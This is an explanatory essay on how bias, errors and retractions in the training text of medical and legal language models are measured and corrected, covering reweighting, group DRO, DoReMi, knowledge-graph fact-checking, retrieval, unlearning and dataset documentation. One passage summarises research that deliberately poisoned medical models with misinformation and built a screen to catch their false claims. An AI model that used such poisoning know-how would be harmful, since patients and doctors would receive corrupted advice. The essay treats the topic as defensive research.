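Counts also miss tone. A doctor can write that a patient "reported" severe pain or "claimed" to have it, but only "claimed" suggests disbelief. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) divides stigmatising language in medical notes into three kinds: blaming patients for their condition, doubting what they say, and maligning their character.

In *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*, Walker, Love and colleagues (2025) looked for stigmatising language in MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston hospital notes that covers intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012. They searched for words such as "noncompliant" and "drug-seeking", then used a classifier to identify which sentences were stigmatising. Black patients had 1.16 times as many stigmatising labels per chart as white patients, while Asian patients had 0.54 times as many and Hispanic patients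 0.74. The gap by insurance was wider, with patients on government insurance having 2.46 times as many labels as those with private cover.

The classifier's precision was 75 per cent, so false alarms alone could account for the smaller ratio, 1.16, if notes on Black patients produced 41 of them for every 75 correct flags instead of the usual 25. False alarms could hardly explain a ratio of 2.46, but illness might explain part of it. Walker and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, and patients with a substance use disorder, for example, had 1.87 times as many labels as those without one. The labels were also concentrated in a few charts. The median patient had none and one patient had 90, perhaps partly because staff copy passages from earlier notes. Removing copied passages before counting would show how much of the gap comes from repetition.

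A classifier built at one hospital may not work at another. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, trained one on maternity notes from Mount Sinai in New York. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.96 at Mount Sinai but below 0.70 on notes from several specialties in Boston. The same word can be a clinical description in one specialty and a judgement on the patient in another.

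The choice of what to count also matters. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* reports that Black patients had higher odds of stigmatising language, but also 1.19 times the odds of language that respected their preferences. Word counts that ignore context are even cruder. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, found "refused" 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in MIMIC-III notes on Black patients and 7.75 times in those on white patients. Some of those uses will be neutral records of a patient's decision. The same audit found no use of "agitated" in notes on Asian patients, which is so unlikely in a database of over a million notes that the counts probably come from a small sample. Of 32 significant associations in a model trained on the notes, 21 were in the opposite direction to the word counts.

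Reweighting is a poor remedy for stigmatising language, because giving more weight to notes on Black patients would also give more weight to that language in them. A developer could instead give the worst notes less weight, or have a model rewrite them, as *Artificial Intolerance* does with a prompt to use neutral wording and keep the clinical facts the same.

### Country, language and date

Developers can measure coverage by country, language and date from catalogue records, without reading the text. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) breaks down HC4, a medical corpus of 89 billion tokens, by source. Research papers and their abstracts make up nearly all of it. Clinical guidelines, which tell doctors what to do, supply 0.03 billion tokens, or about one in 3,000. The team removed all non-English text, and the corpus's two largest sources are snapshots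 from January 2024. Reweighting could raise the share of guidelines, but it could not add a French guideline or a trial published in 2025.

The records needed to measure imbalance are often missing. *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI* (Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,514 abstracts of studies that measured genes, proteins and other molecules in bulk. Only 2.7 per cent reported the participants' ancestry or ethnicity, 4.5 per cent where they came from and 3.1 per cent their sex. Some of the full articles will have given these details, and the automated search missed a few mentions, so the true reporting rates are higher. But a corpus built from abstracts, as part of HC4 is, lacks any details the abstracts omit. Where researchers have kept count, the imbalance can be large. People of European ancestry make up over 78 per cent of participants in studies that search the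 whole genome for links to disease, but 16 per cent of the world's population, a ratio of about 4.9.

### Weights and resampling

Once a developer has group labels and a target, the basic remedy is to give each group an importance weight w = t / p, where t is the group's target share and p is its share of the corpus. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 notes concern group A and 2,000 concern group B, and the developer wants the two groups to count equally. Each A note gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each B note gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. During training, the developer multiplies the loss on each note (the penalty for predicting its words badly) by that note's weight. Each group then has a total weight of 5,000.

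This balance has a statistical cost, because the result now depends heavily on a small number of notes. The effective sample size measures it:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / (8,000 × 0.625² + 2,000 × 2.5²) = 100,000,000 / 15,625 = 6,400

An average over the 10,000 weighted notes is about as precise as one over 6,400 unweighted notes, assuming notes in the two groups vary equally. When two groups are weighted to count equally, this effective size is 4p(1 − p) times the number of notes, where p is the smaller group's share, so it falls quickly as that group shrinks.

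| B's share of 10,000 notes | Weight on each A note | Weight on each B note | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.625 | 2.5 | 6,400 |
| 5% | 0.526 | 10 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 0.505 | 50 | 396 |

Resampling achieves the same balance by changing how often each note appears in training. The developer could drop 6,000 of the A notes, leaving 2,000 from each group, but this discards most of the corpus. Or the developer could repeat each B note so that it appears four times. This increases training by 60 per cent, to 16,000 notes, without adding any information about B. If one of the B notes gives a wrong dose, the model now trains on the error four times. The model may also memorise the repeated notes, which is a privacy risk when they describe real patients.

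The Turkish legal corpus has 31 times as much text from one high court, the Court of Cassation, as from another, the Council of State. To give the two courts equal shares, a developer would have to halve the weight of the Court of Cassation's decisions and count each Council of State decision about 16 times. The effective size of the combined text would fall to about 12 per cent of what it was. A target between the present shares and equality would reduce it far less.

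### Learning the weights during training

Fixed weights take no account of how well the model is doing on each group. If B's notes are easy to predict, 2,000 of them may be plenty. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead trains the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it currently handles worst:

min over θ of max over g of E[ loss(θ; x) | x from group g ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a training example and E is the average over group g. Suppose the average loss is 2.0 on A's notes and 2.6 on B's. Ordinary training lowers the overall average of 2.12, which depends mostly on A. Group DRO lowers B's loss until B is no longer the worse of the two. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) calls this a Rawlsian criterion, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

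Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on models that classify text and images. In the text task, the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Ordinary models had learned to treat words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction, so they did badly on the few sentence pairs where that shortcut fails. At first, group DRO barely improved accuracy on the worst group, which was 66.4 per cent against 65.7 per cent for ordinary training. Both models had fitted the training examples almost perfectly, so there was little training error left to reduce in any group. When the team stopped training early, group DRO reached 77.7 per cent on the worst group and ordinary training 66.0 per cent. Average accuracy was slightly lower with group DRO, at 81.4 per cent against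 82.8.

Small groups remained a problem. In one of the image tasks, a strongly regularised model (one restrained from fitting its training data too closely) was 15.4 points less accurate on new examples from the smallest group than on that group's training examples. For the largest group, the gap was 1.0 point. The smallest group had only 56 training images, and a training method can do little to make up for so few. The method also needs a group label for every training example, but Walker and colleagues, for example, had no recorded race for 10.5 per cent of their patients. *Towards Group Robustness* extends the method to data with some labels missing.

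Text can also have a high loss because nobody could predict it, as with a column of laboratory results. Group DRO would keep concentrating on such text to no purpose. DoReMi, a method from Google DeepMind and Stanford, deals with this by comparing the model with a second model of the same size. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, describe three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the original mixture of sources.
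2. Train a second small model while adjusting the weight of each source. The weight rises with the excess loss, which is the second model's loss minus the reference model's.
3. Average the weights over the whole of step 2, and use them to choose the training text for a large model.

If α is the weight on a source, step 2 solves

min over θ of max over α of Σ α × (loss of the new model − loss of the reference model)

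where the sum runs over the sources and the weights add up to 1. Suppose one source has a loss of 3.0 and a reference loss of 2.9, while another has 2.5 and 2.0. The first is harder to predict, but the second leaves more room for improvement. At each update the method multiplies each weight by e raised to the excess loss, then rescales. Starting from equal weights, the first source would go to about 40 per cent and the second to 60.

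DoReMi used models with 280 million parameters to set the weights for one with 8 billion, which took 8 per cent of the computation needed to train the large model. On the Pile, the large model scored 6.5 points higher on average across five general tests than one trained on the default mixture. But the new weights cut the share of specialised text. PubMed Central fell from 10.7 to 0.5 per cent of the mixture, and FreeLaw, a set of American legal documents, from 3.9 to 0.4 per cent. Text from the open web rose from 11 to 61 per cent.

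The large model still predicted medical and legal text better than the baseline did, so the cuts may have done no harm. However, none of the five tests covered medicine or law, and a rare disease that appears in ten journal articles could easily disappear when a source shrinks by a factor of 23. The weights were also unstable, since a preparatory model with a billion parameters favoured a different collection of web pages. A hospital would do better to apply the method within its medical text, with specialties or patient groups as the sources, than to use it to balance medical text against the rest of the web.

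### Swapping group terms

Counterfactual augmentation changes the text itself. A program finds a sentence such as "He is a software developer" and writes "She is a software developer". The model's developer can keep both sentences (two-sided augmentation), which doubles the affected text, or replace the old sentence with the new one (one-sided augmentation). With the 10,000 notes, the developer could reach equal shares by relabelling 3,000 of group A's notes as group B's, without repeating or losing any text.

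The basic method of swapping terms makes many mistakes. In English, "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his", so the program has to parse the sentence before choosing a word. Görge and colleagues built a more careful version that skips sentences about history or politics, because swapping terms there would make them false. It uses a language model to choose natural replacements and checks the grammar and facts of each new sentence. It also stops swapping when the groups are balanced, whereas the basic method swaps terms in a random half of the eligible sentences. Models fine-tuned on text from their full process, which also removes strong stereotypes, did not consistently do better on tests of bias.

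In medicine, the new notes have a more serious flaw because the 3,000 relabelled notes still describe the symptoms, test results and treatment of group A's patients. This is harmless if the disease looks the same in both groups, and it may help break a false link between the disease and group A. But if group B's patients have different symptoms, the model will learn to associate group A's symptoms with group B.

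### Which baseline?

All these measures and remedies depend on a reference point. Görge and colleagues use equal shares by default but accept population shares for some uses. Hansen and colleagues deny that there is any "ideal distribution" for mentions of groups. If mentions matched the population, for instance, Pacific Islanders would appear in only about 19 of 10,000 notes. Giving each of the six groups in Hansen's table an equal share would mean counting each of those notes about 88 times.

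Lupus, which is much more common in women, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose women are 90 per cent of lupus patients and 80 per cent of the lupus patients described in a corpus. The last row of the table covers a case in which doctors often miss the disease in men, so the developer decides to give men 30 per cent of the text about it.

| Baseline | Target for women | Women's ratio | Weight on text about men |
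|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 50.9% | 1.57 | 2.46 |
| Patient share | 90% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Equal share | 50% | 1.60 | 2.50 |
| Need | 70% | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Women are overrepresented by three of these standards and underrepresented by the fourth. Depending on the standard, the developer would either halve the weight of the text about men or multiply it by as much as 2.5.

People defend each baseline for a different reason. Patient share reflects real differences in who gets the disease, but it also reproduces any failure to diagnose it, since a man with unrecognised lupus is not counted. Population share is easy to look up, but it is the wrong standard for any disease that is truly more common in one group. Equal share gives the model as much practice on men as on women, but it suggests that they fall ill equally often. Need comes closest to what a doctor would want, but someone has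 to judge whose need is greatest and by how much, which can't be determined from census data.

The right weighting depends on what the model is for. A model that estimates how likely a patient is to have lupus should learn from text that covers men and women in roughly the proportions found among patients, because a distorted rate would distort its estimates. A model that describes how the disease looks in men would benefit from more text about men, as long as it gets the overall rate from another source. A developer who wants one model for both could keep the reweighted case descriptions and add a few plain statements of the true rates.

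The same disease shows where swapping terms goes wrong. "She has lupus and joint pain" can safely become "He has lupus and joint pain", since some men have both. "Her lupus worsened during pregnancy" cannot be changed in the same way, and "Lupus is much more common in women than in men" becomes false when the terms are swapped. A fact-checker could catch both errors. But if the program swaps only the harmless sentences until men and women appear equally often, every sentence may be believable while the corpus as a whole implies that half of all lupus patients are men.

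## The case for correcting the model's answers instead of the corpus

Filtering and reweighting both happen before training, so neither helps when a journal retracts a trial the week after training ends. People who would rather correct a model's answers argue that knowledge changes daily, while developers retrain large models far less often. They also argue that nobody can vet a modern corpus. Reading day and night at 300 tokens a minute, one person would need about 200,000 years to read the 32 trillion tokens used to train the smaller DeepSeek model. Answers are far shorter. In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) found that answers from three medical models contained three to five separate claims on average, which their program could check in a second or two.

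A developer can check the model's claims against a database of medical facts, or give the model current sources along with the question. A developer can also change the model without changing the corpus, either by training it further on correct answers or by "unlearning", which is meant to remove a particular claim from the model.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. Each link is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (ibuprofen, may cause, gastrointestinal bleeding). In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a checker called FAITH, which works in four steps:

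1. GPT-4o splits the answer into triples, guided by five examples that clinicians wrote.
2. The program looks up each subject and object in UMLS, a medical reference system covering 3.4 million concepts, so that "haemoptysis" and "Hemoptysis" count as the same thing. If it can't find one of them, it labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the score.
3. It finds the shortest chain of links between the subject and the object.
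4. It scores the chain, then averages the scores of all the claims in the answer.

The score for one claim is

W = S × [ Σ e^(α·PR(eᵢ)) / u(rᵢ₋₁, r̂) + 1 / u(rₖ₋₁, r̂) ]⁻¹

Here r̂ is the relation in the claim, the r's are the relations along the chain, and S is their average similarity in meaning to r̂. The sum runs over the entities eᵢ in the middle of the chain. PR measures how well connected an entity is, u measures how closely two relations go together in the graph, and α is a constant, set to 100. Suppose S is 0.8 and every u is 1. A direct link scores 0.8. If the chain passes through one vague, heavily connected entity such as "disease", and the exponential for that entity is 1.5, the score falls to 0.8 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.32. A negative score suggests the graph contradicts the claim. Zhou and colleagues found that these scores agreed with clinicians' judgements considerably better than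 scores from the other automatic methods they tried.

The best-known screen of this kind comes from Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, who built it to catch false claims from models they had deliberately trained on medical misinformation. It compares the relations in a model's output with those in biomedical knowledge graphs. According to Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025), the screen marks any claim that it cannot verify in the graph as potential misinformation, and the team tested it on 1,000 passages. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. Since F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, the precision must have been

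P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

so about one flag in five was a false alarm.

Precision would probably be much lower in a hospital, where harmful answers should be rarer than in the test. If half of the 1,000 test passages were harmful, the screen wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of the sound ones. At that rate, in a hospital where 2 per cent of answers were harmful, only about 8 per cent of the flags would be correct. But a false alarm does less harm here than in a corpus, because the program can show the doctor a warning or have the model generate another answer, and no training text is lost. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, also describes the screen as fast enough for near-real-time use on consumer hardware, with any model.

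Structured databases can also find dangers that a language model misses. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison on real patients' medication lists. The standard method, based on three established drug-checking systems, found 280 clinically relevant potential interactions, while GPT-4, an older model, found 80.

### What a graph cannot judge

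A graph contains only the relations its builders put in. *MHGraphBench* (2026), a test of mental health knowledge, warns that a missing relation does not show that a claim is false, and that graphs may lag behind current evidence. Any screen therefore needs a policy for claims it cannot find. The screen from Alber and colleagues flags them, which penalises true new discoveries, while FAITH sets them aside, which lets new falsehoods through.

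Ji and colleagues compared two graphs to see how much coverage matters. DRKG, a graph built for finding new uses for drugs, contained 62.7 per cent of the pairs of entities in the claims, and the larger collection BioPortal contained 94.2 per cent. Text checks alone marked 14.6 per cent of the claims from the model Meditron3-8B as contradicted. Adding DRKG raised this to 27.3 per cent, while adding BioPortal with a stricter rule lowered it to 13.5 per cent. Ji and colleagues attribute the rise to false contradictions about entities DRKG doesn't cover. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, since adding DRKG lowered the figure for another model from 20.7 to 10.4 per cent, and the two graphs also store different kinds of relation.

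A triple also has little room for conditions. "Aspirin treats fever" is true in general, but aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, in a child with a viral infection. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026), which extracts a graph from clinical guidelines, reports that extraction can make context-specific advice look universal. Even among the triples that its structural check rated best, only 47.6 per cent were correct.

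Doses and units cause similar trouble. Artsi and colleagues note that laboratories in the United States report HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, as a percentage, while British ones use millimoles per mole. An answer that mixed up the two scales would still pass a check against a graph that links HbA1c to diabetes. The check would also miss an omitted warning or a demeaning description of a patient.

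### Retrieving current sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, the developer keeps a searchable index of documents. When a user asks a question, a program finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. If a legislature amends a law, the developer can replace the text in the index the same day without retraining the model. Retrieval also lets the user see the source, which a model cannot reliably supply without retrieval.

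But retrieval moves the problem of false text from the corpus to the index. An index limited to current statutes might contain few errors, while the open web contains many. In 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised people to add glue to pizza and to eat rocks, apparently because the model had treated jokes as facts. Private records can mislead a model too. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts and found that they could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media health discussions.

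A model may also keep using what it learned in training. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a summary of the work by Alber and colleagues, reports that once a model had trained on false information, retrieval had only limited success in filtering it out. Training on human feedback did little better. A graph screen avoids this problem because it checks only the finished answer.

### Training towards correct answers

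Developers can also collect questions that a model gets wrong and ask experts to write correct answers or choose the better of two attempts. Further training then raises the probability of the correct or preferred answers and, in some methods, lowers that of the rejected ones. This can work well on the errors it targets, as it did for the medical risk scores that Ye and colleagues recomputed. But performance on other medical tests barely improved, so a developer who wants to fix many unrelated errors would probably need to collect examples of each.

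### Unlearning a single claim

Unlearning works in the opposite direction, by making an unwanted answer less likely. The simplest version, called gradient difference, updates the model's parameters θ like this:

θ′ = θ − η·w_r·∇L_retain + η·w_f·∇L_forget

L_retain is the loss on material the model should keep, and L_forget is the loss on the claim it should forget. Each step changes the parameters to lower the first loss and raise the second. ∇ gives the direction in which a loss increases fastest, η sets the size of the step, and the two weights w set the balance between keeping and forgetting. Another method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats the unwanted answer as one a judge has rejected and pushes its probability below what the original model gave it.

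In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (August 2026) tested whether such methods remove a claim from a model or only stop the model from giving it in response to particular questions. They had GPT-5 extract the main claims from papers in Dolma, the corpus behind the open OLMo models. This gave them 170 claims from computer science, 127 from medicine and 141 from papers that journals had since retracted. GPT-5 then wrote eight questions about each claim, in formats such as multiple choice and true or false. The team kept the questions that an OLMo model answered reliably and divided them into two sets.

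They trained a model to forget the answers in one set and tested it on both. If the training had removed the claim itself, scores should have fallen on both sets. They also measured damage to other knowledge with questions about related papers, questions about background details from the same papers, and general tests such as MMLU. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers. The version of NPO shown also trains on material the model should keep.

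| Model and method | Set it trained to forget | Set 1 | Set 2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before unlearning | None | 87.9 | 84.6 | 58.8 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | Set 1 | 44.6 | 78.5 | 58.9 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | Set 2 | 54.9 | 44.1 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3, before unlearning | None | 84.6 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3, gradient difference | Set 1 | 67.9 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3, NPO | Set 1 | 33.1 | 12.8 | 51.1 |
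| Llama 3, NPO | Set 2 | 44.4 | 1.8 | 56.4 |

When OLMo was trained to forget set 1, its score fell by 43 points on those questions but only 6 on the other questions about the same claims. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular wordings, but their results are less uniform. Training OLMo to forget set 2 also lowered its score on set 1 by 33 points, and NPO lowered Llama's scores on both sets, though it also lowered its MMLU score by 8 to 14 points. A score of 1.8 per cent is far below chance on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, so the model had probably learned to avoid the right answers or the expected format rather than forgotten the answers.

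A high score after unlearning doesn't always prove that the model retains a paper, either. A model could infer, for example, the computer science claim that fine-tuning a system on English job titles improves its results in English and worsens them in other languages. The tests also covered only small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Even after perfect unlearning, a model couldn't tell a patient who asked about a retracted trial that its findings had been withdrawn, so a developer might do better to teach the model about the retraction.

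### Leaving the model to judge its sources

This effort is necessary because models can't reliably recognise bad sources by themselves. Thelwall tested three offline models on 161 retracted papers, and they missed more than four in five of the retractions, even though the journals had retracted the papers at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The reason given was often that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that the models were searching the prompt instead of using what they had learned. Given the full text of sound articles, the models wrongly called them retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers, although some of those 55 included a detailed, invented retraction notice.

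Knowing which source is better does not guarantee that a model will use it. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models documents labelled with their web addresses and told them to ignore untrustworthy ones. Most of the documents were imitations of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and they described invented agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models could not rely on memory. There were three tasks:

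| Task | GPT-4o errors | o3 errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only an unreliable source has the answer | 99–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Choose the reliable source when two disagree | 10–34% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Write a summary without using the unreliable source | 20–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

The models did best when they had a good source to compare with the bad one. In 11 of the 12 pairings in the second task, for example, OpenAI's o3 made errors in at most 8 per cent of cases. The models did much worse when the bad source contained information the good one lacked. In one case, Gemini identified a fan fiction story as creative writing in its written reasoning, yet its summary included a grant programme that appeared only in that story. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Larger models did not consistently beat smaller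 ones from the same family, but models that reasoned at length before answering usually did better than those that didn't.

Medical evidence can mislead models even when its content is absurd. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the real treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models then had to judge whether the treatment raised, lowered or did not change the outcome, with "uncertain" as a fourth option. The models often expressed uncertainty about the strange treatments when they had no reports, but with the reports they mostly reasoned as if bowling balls and mustard gas were ordinary medicine. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, no model answered "uncertain" more than 13 percentage points more often, on average,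 than it did for the real treatments. Fine-tuning on medical text did not make the one medical model tested any more cautious.

Mo and colleagues also examined how a small model internally represented the word "toaster". After about six mentions in the altered reports, the representation closely resembled that of a real treatment. Adding warnings from a second model, or having the model first answer from memory, helped only slightly.

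The models arguably did what they were asked, since the questions began "Given these studies" and a faithful summary of a fake trial reports the fake result. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the documents they receive, but do not say exactly where the limit should be. The result still weakens the case for retrieval as a remedy, because a system that accepts whatever it retrieves depends entirely on someone else to keep false studies out of the index.

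### Combining several checks

People who prefer to clean the corpus reply that every check on answers also misses some errors. The screen from Alber and colleagues missed 8 per cent of the harmful content in its test. The text checkers that Ji and colleagues trained reached an F1 score of only 41.3 per cent at recognising claims that GPT-4.1 had labelled as contradicted. These misses can also recur as long as the false claim remains in the model.

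The counter-reply is that a developer can use several checks together. If one misses 8 per cent of harmful claims and another misses 30 per cent, and their misses are unrelated, only 2.4 per cent get past both. The misses of the three models in Thelwall's results were related. At least one of the models recognised 36 of the 161 retractions, compared with about 63 if their verdicts had been unrelated, because they tended to fail on the same papers. Running three similar language models therefore gives weak protection.

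A graph and a text checker are more promising partners because they use different evidence. Ji and colleagues first estimate the probability p that the retrieved passages support a claim, then calculate a score s for how well the graph supports it. If p is above 0.7 and s is below 0.3, they combine the two:

logit(P) = β × logit(p) + (1 − β) × logit(s), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

Otherwise they use p alone, so a gap in the graph does less damage. In their example, an answer claims that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages do not mention Reye's syndrome, and the text checker gives the claim a probability of 0.93. The graph score is only 0.05, and the combined probability falls to 0.18, low enough to reject the claim. In a targeted human study, combining the two checks modestly raised agreement with the judges, from 63.4 to 69.8 per cent. González,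 Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025) also use both kinds of evidence in a tool called TripleCheck, but it highlights unsupported claims and leaves the decision to the user.

More checks produce more false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 20 per cent of correct answers, and either flag triggers a warning, 36 per cent of correct answers will carry one. Doctors who see that many warnings may stop reading them.

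One of the safest layers to add is a lookup in an official register. A program can check each retrieved paper against the Retraction Watch database before the paper reaches the model. A developer could run the same check on the corpus, but a check at the time of the question uses current data. The lookup doesn't catch a retracted finding that the model learned in training and repeats without citing a source. For that, a developer still needs a clean corpus or a check on the claim itself.

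## The case for publishing what a model was trained on

Filtering, reweighting and checking answers all depend on the developer knowing what to look for. People who favour disclosure argue that no developer can know this in advance, because others will use the model in places and for tasks the developer never considered. For instance, a company may tune a model on notes from one large Boston hospital, and a rural clinic in Kenya may later adopt it. If the company has published the source of the notes, the clinic can test the model on its own patients' cases before relying on it.

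Outside researchers also find faults that developers miss. Gracia could count the uncorrected errors in EU law because MultiLegalPile is public, and Jia and colleagues could search for claims about vaccines and autism because Dolma is public too. How much disclosure helps depends on how much detail the developer gives. Both studies used the text itself. A summary that listed "EU legislation" among the sources might have prompted a lawyer to ask about corrigenda, but it would not have revealed that they were missing.

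### Documentation formats

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for describing a dataset. One is the data statement, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed in 2018 for language datasets. According to *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a data statement covers the reasons for choosing the text, the language variety, the setting in which people spoke or wrote, and the characteristics of the text. The statement also covers the demographics of the speakers and, separately, of the annotators, who labelled the data. Describing the two groups separately matters in medicine, where doctors in Boston may have written the notes and students in another country may have written the questions about them.

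Datasheets for datasets, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, can be used for data of any kind. They are named after the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A datasheet has sections on motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The maintenance section is especially useful in law, because it should state whether anyone will correct the dataset when a legislature repeals a statute.

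Data cards, which researchers at Google introduced in 2022, provide similar information for readers with varying expertise. They arrange the questions at three levels of detail, so a manager can read just a one-line answer and an engineer can continue to the details.

Croissant is a shared vocabulary for describing datasets in a form meant for programs to read. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released it in 2024. Croissant extends schema.org, which websites use to describe their contents to search engines. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files and the structure of its records, and an extension adds fields for known biases and for how people collected and labelled the data. With these fields filled in, a program could search thousands of datasets for, say, clinical notes written before 2013.

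The longer forms become hard to manage when a developer combines hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues point out that even thorough datasheets are difficult to merge into one readable document. Their alternative is the data provenance card, a kind of bibliography that software generates from stored fields such as language, licence, source and date. Developers can merge two cards by joining them. But a card has no room for longer explanations, such as how a hospital chose its patients.

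*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers also log their decisions. For each part of a corpus, the log would record the source, the collection method, the licence, the filtering policy, the version that entered training and who approved any exceptions. An auditor could then trace a released model to the exact text it was trained on.

The table shows the main fields filled in for a fictional example, a fine-tuning set of 12,000 questions and answers about heart failure that a company built from a hospital's notes.

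| Field | Entry | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tuning a model to answer hospital doctors' questions about heart failure | Datasheet |
| Source | Notes on 3,100 patients at one teaching hospital, 2016 to 2022 | Datasheet |
| Language | British English with hospital abbreviations | Data statement |
| Authors of the answers | Eight cardiologists (4,000 answers) and a language model (8,000) | Data statement |
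| Patients | 38% women, against 47% of heart-failure patients in the region | Datasheet |
| Known errors | Cardiologists checked 400 of the model's answers and found 22 wrong | Datasheet |
| Cleaning | Removal of names; check of cited articles against Retraction Watch on 3 March 2026, with 9 items deleted | Datasheet, audit log |
| Exceptions | Ethics board approved the use of notes on patients who have died | Audit log |
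| Unsuitable uses | Children; patients on dialysis | Datasheet |
| Maintenance | None after June 2026 | Datasheet |

A hospital thinking of buying the model could act on several of these entries. Women's representation ratio is 38 / 47, or 0.81, so the hospital might test the model on more female cases. The error rate in the checked sample is 5.5 per cent, which suggests that about 440 of the 8,000 machine-written answers are wrong. Because the retraction check has a date, the hospital only needs to look for retractions after 3 March. It still has to trust the company on all of this, since it cannot see the notes.

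### The Data Provenance Initiative

Few datasets come with such complete documentation. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 widely used collections. For each dataset, Mahari and colleagues recorded the original sources, creators, languages and licence. Repeated repackaging had often obscured the original sources, so volunteers went through about 500 academic papers to recover them.

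The group compared the licences it found with those listed on the sites where developers usually get data. The table gives the results for Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models and datasets. Mahari and colleagues counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence, a choice they acknowledge is open to dispute.

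| Licence according to the audit | Datasets | Hugging Face: commercial use allowed | Hugging Face: no licence given | Hugging Face: non-commercial or academic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 856 | 176 | 677 | 3 |
| No licence found | 570 | 164 | 395 | 11 |
| Non-commercial or academic only | 432 | 122 | 217 | 93 |
| Total | 1,858 | 462 | 1,289 | 107 |

Hugging Face listed no licence for 69 per cent of the datasets, and the audit cut that share to 31 per cent. The paper reports that 66 per cent of Hugging Face's licences were in the wrong category, but in about three-quarters of those cases Hugging Face had listed no licence when one existed. Wrong labels are less common but still a serious problem for a company. Of the 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use, 122 (26 per cent) had a licence that forbade it. Mahari and colleagues think that people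 who upload datasets often mistake the licence on the accompanying code for a licence on the data.

Sites that get licences wrong this often are unlikely to have reliable details of which patients the text describes, because a licence is one of the easiest facts to record about a dataset. A wrong licence doesn't make a medical claim false, but restrictive licences can produce representation bias. More than 35 per cent of the datasets in the Turkic, Japonic and Sino-Tibetan language families were closed to commercial use, so a company that respects the terms ends up with less text in those languages.

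To measure coverage by country, the group calculated a score:

S = Σ p × n

Here p is the share of a country's people who speak a language, n is the number of datasets that contain it, and the sum runs over all languages. English-speaking and Western European countries scored highest, while much of Asia, Africa and South America had little coverage. The score probably overstates how well some countries are covered. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's people speak English, which appears in 1,000 datasets, and 50 per cent speak a local language that appears in four. The score is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 4 = 702, of which 700 comes from English. Mahari and colleagues add that even text in the languages of poorer regions almost always came from North American or European creators and websites.

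Specialised text was scarce too. Encyclopedias supplied text for 21.5 per cent of the datasets and social media for 15.9 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for biomedical sources and 2.8 per cent for academic papers. Legal text was also among the least common. Seven per cent of the datasets came from a collection of web pages that the makers had not identified.

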